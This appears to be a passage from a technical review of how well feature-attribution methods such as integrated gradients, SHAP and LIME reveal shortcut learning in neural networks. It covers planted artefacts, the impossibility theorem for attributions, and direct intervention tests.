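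Papers mention other artefacts mainly as reasons to use attributions. The review *Gold- or Silver-Nanoparticle SERS Platforms for Plasma-Based Diagnostics and AI-Driven Analysis* states that attributions let researchers determine whether a prediction depends on molecular vibrations or on background interference, instrument variability or noise. The simulated experiments do not test this claim, because none of their artefacts correlated with the label, whereas drift correlated with the gas in the wind-tunnel recordings. An experimenter could test it with the watermark study's design, by giving the "cancer" spectra a steeper fluorescence background.

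A wavenumber shift would be especially hard to recognise. If a peak with a height of 1 and a width $\sigma$ of 5 cm⁻¹ shifts by 1 cm⁻¹, the intensity changes by about 0.12 on each flank, up on one side and down on the other, but by only 0.02 at the old centre. If a network relied on this shift, a faithful attribution map would highlight the flanks of a real peak, and a chemist would probably take that as evidence that the network had found the right molecule.

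### When a map lands on known bands

Because their maps match the known peaks of oils, Contreras and colleagues conclude that their network uses adequate information and has no bias. *Resolving Single-Peptide Phosphorylation Dynamics in Plasmonic Nanopores using Physics-Informed Bi-Path Model* (2026) similarly compares integrated gradients with the positions where peaks often occur, to verify that a classifier relies on meaningful features.

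A match between an attribution map and known chemical bands does not by itself show that the network relies on those bands. A plot of the difference between the average spectra of two classes can highlight the same bands without using the network. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also favours tall peaks, as it favours bright pixels in images.

The SMX study measured agreement with chemistry and faithfulness separately, on eight sets of X-ray fluorescence and gamma-ray spectra. For the neural networks, SMX's rankings matched the experts' lists of plausible zones significantly better than SHAP's did. But SHAP did better on the faithfulness test, where masking its highest-ranked zones changed the networks' outputs significantly more. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that SMX's agreement with the experts partly reflects how the experts drew the zones. A random ranking would be a useful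 control, because if 15 of 20 zones are plausible, an average of 75% of its highest-ranked zones will be plausible too.

An engineer can test whether the network relies on the band by flattening it and counting how many predictions change, then doing the same to an equally wide region elsewhere as a control. Even then, *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* (2026) cautions that a discriminative region may not identify the molecular mechanism. Several molecules can contribute to the same band, so a chemist would also need to prepare samples with different amounts of the suspected molecule and check whether the band and the network's output change together.

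## What can a passed test not show?

An attribution method might pass a controlled test by giving a hospital stamp a high score in networks that rely on the stamp and a score near zero in networks that don't. Passing doesn't justify the conclusion that the method will also reveal what a network outside the test relies on. For two of the most popular methods, there is a proof that some conclusions of this kind are no better than guesses.

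### Nuisances nobody thought to vary

A test covers only the nuisances that someone thought to vary. In medical imaging alone, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts. Passing many tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has a full list of nuisances to sample from at random. Experimenters test the ones that are easy to imagine and plant, and these may also be the easiest for the method to find.

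Good data collection reduces the number of nuisances that matter. If an experimenter records the classes in random order, she breaks the link between the label and anything that changes during recording, including changes she doesn't know about. Random order does not break a link between the label and a patient's age, because age doesn't depend on the order of recording.

Randomising backgrounds afterwards is harder. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes software that cuts the object out of a training image and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, which breaks the link between background and label. But the algorithm needs each image's background attribute as input, so someone must already have identified the problem. It also leaves the object unchanged.

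For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed over three million small objects, such as almonds and wheat grains, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. They recorded one class at a time and cleaned the machine after every run, which kept the classes from mixing but did not randomise the order. The lighting might have changed between runs, so they checked whether the class could be identified from the background and found that it could not. But the lamps also light the objects, and this check cannot rule out that the almonds in one run were slightly brighter than those in the next.

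### Nuisances without a location

Many tests measure how much attribution falls on the mark. Blur and lightness affect the whole image, so there is no separate marked region to score. If the whole image were treated as the marked region, relative importance would be 1 for every map and every network.

One reply is that attributions can still contain the effect of such a nuisance, but in their total instead of in a region. Suppose a lamp brightens every pixel by the same small fraction $\lambda$, so that $x_i$ becomes $(1 + \lambda)x_i$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

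$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,f\big((1+\lambda)x\big)\Big|_{\lambda=0} = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. If two regions score +6 and −6, the heatmap looks vivid, but the scores sum to 0 and a slight brightening has no effect, because the network compares the regions with each other. If they score +1 and +1, the heatmap is faint, but the network does respond to brightness. An engineer who judges by the colours will conclude that brightness matters in the first case and not in the second. She would know to sum the scores only if she already suspected brightness, and testing for blur would need a different formula.

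Some nuisances have no simple formula. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) deals with the view, the direction from which the machine takes the X-ray. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on data with ten strengths of correlation between view and disease. They then used an image generator to show each test chest from another view, and compared the predictions for the two images. This revealed shortcuts that did not show up in accuracy figures, and it required no attribution map, but it works only if the generator changes nothing except the view.

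### From planted marks to natural ones

A planted mark is useful as a reference only if it is commutable, meaning that attribution methods respond to it as they do to natural artefacts. They may not, because an experimenter usually adds the same mark to many finished images, while a real hospital tag may vary in size and come with a particular scanner's contrast. A network may rely on the tag and the contrast together.

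Experimenters can reduce this problem by planting artefacts that already occur in the data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using training data in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the "bad" actor's name to positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and adding the "good" actor's name to negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

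They then took 1,000 positive reviews and scored each one twice, once with the bad actor's name and once with a random name of the same length and gender. This is a good control because both names are equally conspicuous. LIME and the researchers' own method, which traces the output of a few attention heads back to the words, both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. In reviews without planted names, the researchers' method was also better than the other two at finding a natural shortcut, the rating "4/10", which is encouraging but only one example.

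Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for natural artefacts in ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in this case, and can run with some of them missing. The researchers removed one patch $k$ at a time and recorded how much the confidence in the correct class fell, $\Delta_k$. They then compared the patches outside the box that marks the object with those inside it:

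$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 was treated as a sign of a spurious correlation. In some classes, many images had high values for several models, and common sources of these values included watermarks and background artefacts. The values differed greatly depending on how a model was trained, even when the architecture was the same.

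These are real artefacts in ordinary photographs, but the study does not settle whether attribution methods find them. It uses patch removal as both the attribution and the intervention, so there is no separate reference value. The ratio of the average drop outside the box to the average drop inside can also mislead. If the drops are 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio is 2, although no typical patch matters much. A watermark that covers four patches may score low because removing one leaves the other three.

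### From small networks to large ones

Most of the controlled tests used small image networks. Current language models are far larger and use a different architecture, so a method that works on the small networks may fail on language models.

Researchers do evaluate attributions on larger models, but usually with a different kind of test. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes tests on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the internal representations of the highest-scoring words with zeros and measured how much the probability of the correct next word fell. This shows whether the scores predict the effect of deleting words, but not how a method treats a conspicuous word that the model ignores, because the experiment had no nuisance with a known effect. The zeros may also disturb the model in the same way that black patches disturb an image network.

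Planting a nuisance in a large model is feasible. The actor names that sharply cut GPT-2's accuracy appeared in only about 70 of 24,862 training reviews. But such an experiment tests only a shortcut that the model learns in a short final round of training. Shortcuts learned during the much longer original training may work differently inside the model, and attribution methods may treat them differently.

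### One failure and one success

Passing a test on one network does not establish that a method is faithful, because that claim covers every network and a single failure would refute it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that a language model's average attention to each word gave effective attributions for some models but not for others. Someone who had tested only a model where it worked would have recommended the method.

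A failed test is also limited evidence, because it refutes only the combination of the method, its settings and the reference value. In the hand-made networks of AttributionLab, integrated gradients failed with one baseline and passed with another. The experimenter therefore has to find out which part of the combination caused the failure.

However, an engineer doesn't need a claim about every network. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that claims about how models work should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a narrow claim can meet that standard. She could claim, for example, that a method detects stamps in networks of one design, trained on chest X-rays from her hospitals. Such networks, unlike nuisances, are easy to sample. If she trains 30 of them with different seeds and the method passes on all 30, she can say with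 95% confidence that it would pass on at least 90% of networks trained that way ($0.05^{1/30} = 0.905$), though only for stamps.

### The impossibility theorem

More tests can close some of these gaps, but not the one that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) identifies. Its theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

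To see what follows, take a model that is such a sum, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Linearity lets us look at one feature at a time, and completeness then fixes its score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

Here $X_j$ is the feature's value in the baseline data. The formula contains the output at the current value and an average over the baseline, but no term for the effect of a small change in the feature. We can therefore give the score any value by changing $f_j$ away from $x_j$ while leaving it the same near $x_j$.

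Suppose the feature is the brightness of a mark, currently 0.9, and the baseline is 0. The table shows four models whose outputs follow straight lines between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Score | If the mark gets slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |
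| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

Small changes in the mark can affect the model's output even when the score is zero (B), and a positive score doesn't mean that a brighter mark raises the output (D).

The theorem applies this to any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether a model responds to a change in a feature. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of a correct answer among models that respond in a given way, and specificity its lowest chance among models that don't respond. Then

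$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 for both, so no rule can beat guessing. The same holds for other questions about the feature, such as whether increasing it will raise or lower the output.

Two conditions must hold. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. Second, the model class must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks of rectified linear units meet the second condition.

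### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might never produce a model like B or D, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They proved that for simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models under certain baselines.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to judge whether the output responds to a feature and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

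The image results provide little evidence about stamps and watermarks, because each feature was a single pixel, while a stamp changes hundreds of pixels together. In the plotted results, the researchers changed that pixel by up to 10% of its range. They found similar results for limits between 1% and 50%.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative only if it narrows the functions that the model could be to a less complex set. By this strict definition, even plain gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. A gradient gives the exact slope at one point, but it fails because the function could still do anything a short distance away. Gradients become informative if we know that the function has no steep slopes or sharp bends, and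 SHAP does if we know that the trees are shallow. Developers can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds for a whole neighbourhood of the input.

### Questions that escape the theorem

Attributions describe a linear model correctly. The gradient shows without error whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes.

The theorem also does not cover a feature with only two values, such as a stamp that is present or absent. If the baseline is "absent" and the stamp's effect adds to the rest, completeness makes the stamp's score equal to the change in output when the engineer removes it. Model C's score of 1, for example, correctly gives the effect of removing the mark, although it is wrong as a guide to small changes in brightness. In real networks the stamp interacts with other features, so the match is no longer exact. A black baseline also differs from an image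 without the stamp.

Grouping features can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for scores that cover whole groups.

Finally, anyone can answer these questions by running the model. Suppose that changing a feature by 1 can change the output by at most $L$. If an engineer tries $n$ random values within a range of $\delta$, she never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

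$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give her a 92% chance. If she doesn't know which change to look for, the number of runs she needs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. But if she suspects a particular stamp, she needs two runs per image, one with the stamp and one without.

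All of this assumes an honest developer, but Günther and colleagues note that people can also make models that use a prohibited feature without its use showing in the attributions.

### Why not measure the response directly?

Testing an attribution method requires a nuisance that the experimenter can vary. This raises a serious objection to the whole approach, because the experimenter can then measure the nuisance's effect directly by running the model with and without it. The attribution seems to add only a second measurement with its own errors.

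Two image studies from 2026 show how much one can learn from a network's outputs alone. In one, a background check, Krumpl and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to distinguish seven kinds of almond, then repeated the training with the background replaced by plain blue, and again with the almond covered in blue. The table gives each network's accuracy on all three versions of the test images. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

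| Trained on | Original images | Plain background | Almond covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.60% | 91.35% | 13.97% |
| Plain background | 95.79% | 94.97% | 13.97% |
| Almond covered | 18.81% | 18.81% | 18.81% |

The backgrounds evidently contain almost nothing that a network could use to identify the almond. Krumpl and colleagues also conclude that the network does not use background features, but this goes a little too far. When the background changed, the accuracy of the network trained on original images fell by 4.25 percentage points, or about 115 of some 2,700 test images. The network may have reacted to the unfamiliar plain blue, or it may have used the real background to find the edge of the almond. In either case it relied on the background, and the researchers could measure this without a heatmap.

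In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied five object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. When the researchers moved single objects onto photographs of other scenes, the detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects and made 33% to 61% fewer false detections. For most of the missed objects, the detectors proposed no suitable box, not even one with low confidence.

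The researchers also measured how often each kind of object normally occurs in each kind of scene. In the least compatible fifth of these object-scene pairs, the share of objects that received a suitable box fell by 22.5%, compared with 3.6% in the middle fifth. Both groups involved cutting and pasting, so it cannot easily explain the difference. Unedited photographs showed a similar pattern, with 29% to 66% more misses in the least compatible fifth than in the middle one. Surprisingly, the detectors also did worse when objects were in their most typical scenes, which a heatmap of one picture would not have revealed.

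Direct tests have problems too. Blacking out an animal leaves an animal-shaped hole, which can reveal its pose, as *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) points out. A network can still pick up the coarse layout of a blurred background, according to *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026). In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), all 35 image classifiers did better than chance on backgrounds without the object. But *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cautions that a high score on part of the input does not show that a model uses that part when it has the rest. These problems don't favour attributions over direct tests, because testing an attribution method requires the same interventions for its reference values.

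### Attributions as a source of candidates

To test for a shortcut directly, an engineer must already suspect it. Lee and colleagues observe that people often discover shortcuts "manually by chance or intuition". An attribution for a single image can point to a possible shortcut, which the engineer can then confirm or reject by intervention. Researchers found the horse watermark this way.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same sequence to a network's internal features. For seven ImageNet classes, the researchers traced which features contributed to the classification of a single image. For a freight car, one of these features responded to graffiti. When they switched off the spurious features they had found, the network relied less on the shortcuts and lost little accuracy. The researchers already knew that these classes had shortcuts, because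 earlier work had reported them.

Methods other than heatmaps can also identify suspected shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link a prediction to regions of specific training images, and report that this exposes patch shortcuts that conventional attribution methods miss.

How much work attributions save depends on what share of the networks they flag rely on an artefact, and on how much work each check takes. If that share is $p$, an engineer needs on average $1/p$ checks to find one such network. In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 networks relied on an artefact, compared with 14% of those flagged. Checking only the flagged networks therefore reduces the average from ten checks to about seven. This reduction is worthwhile if each check requires new recordings or chemical samples, but not if it requires only two runs of a network.

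Attribution can also take more computation than testing the inputs directly. LIME needed 3,000 model runs for each film review in the actor experiment, whereas deleting each word of a two-sentence excerpt in turn would take far fewer. Methods that need little computation, such as the gradient, are more useful when there are many combinations to check. For example, 196 image patches form 19,110 pairs.

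An experiment could settle whether attributions save work in finding shortcuts. Several teams would receive the same networks, some with natural shortcuts that the organisers had confirmed by intervention and some without. Every team could run the same number of interventions. One team would choose them using attribution maps, another by studying the networks' mistakes, and another using edge-filter maps that merely look like attributions. Attributions would save work if the team that had them confirmed more shortcuts in the same total time, including the time spent computing and reading the maps. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations with experts on real tasks remain rare. In the user studies by Adebayo and colleagues, participants could only rate a network, not test their suspicions.
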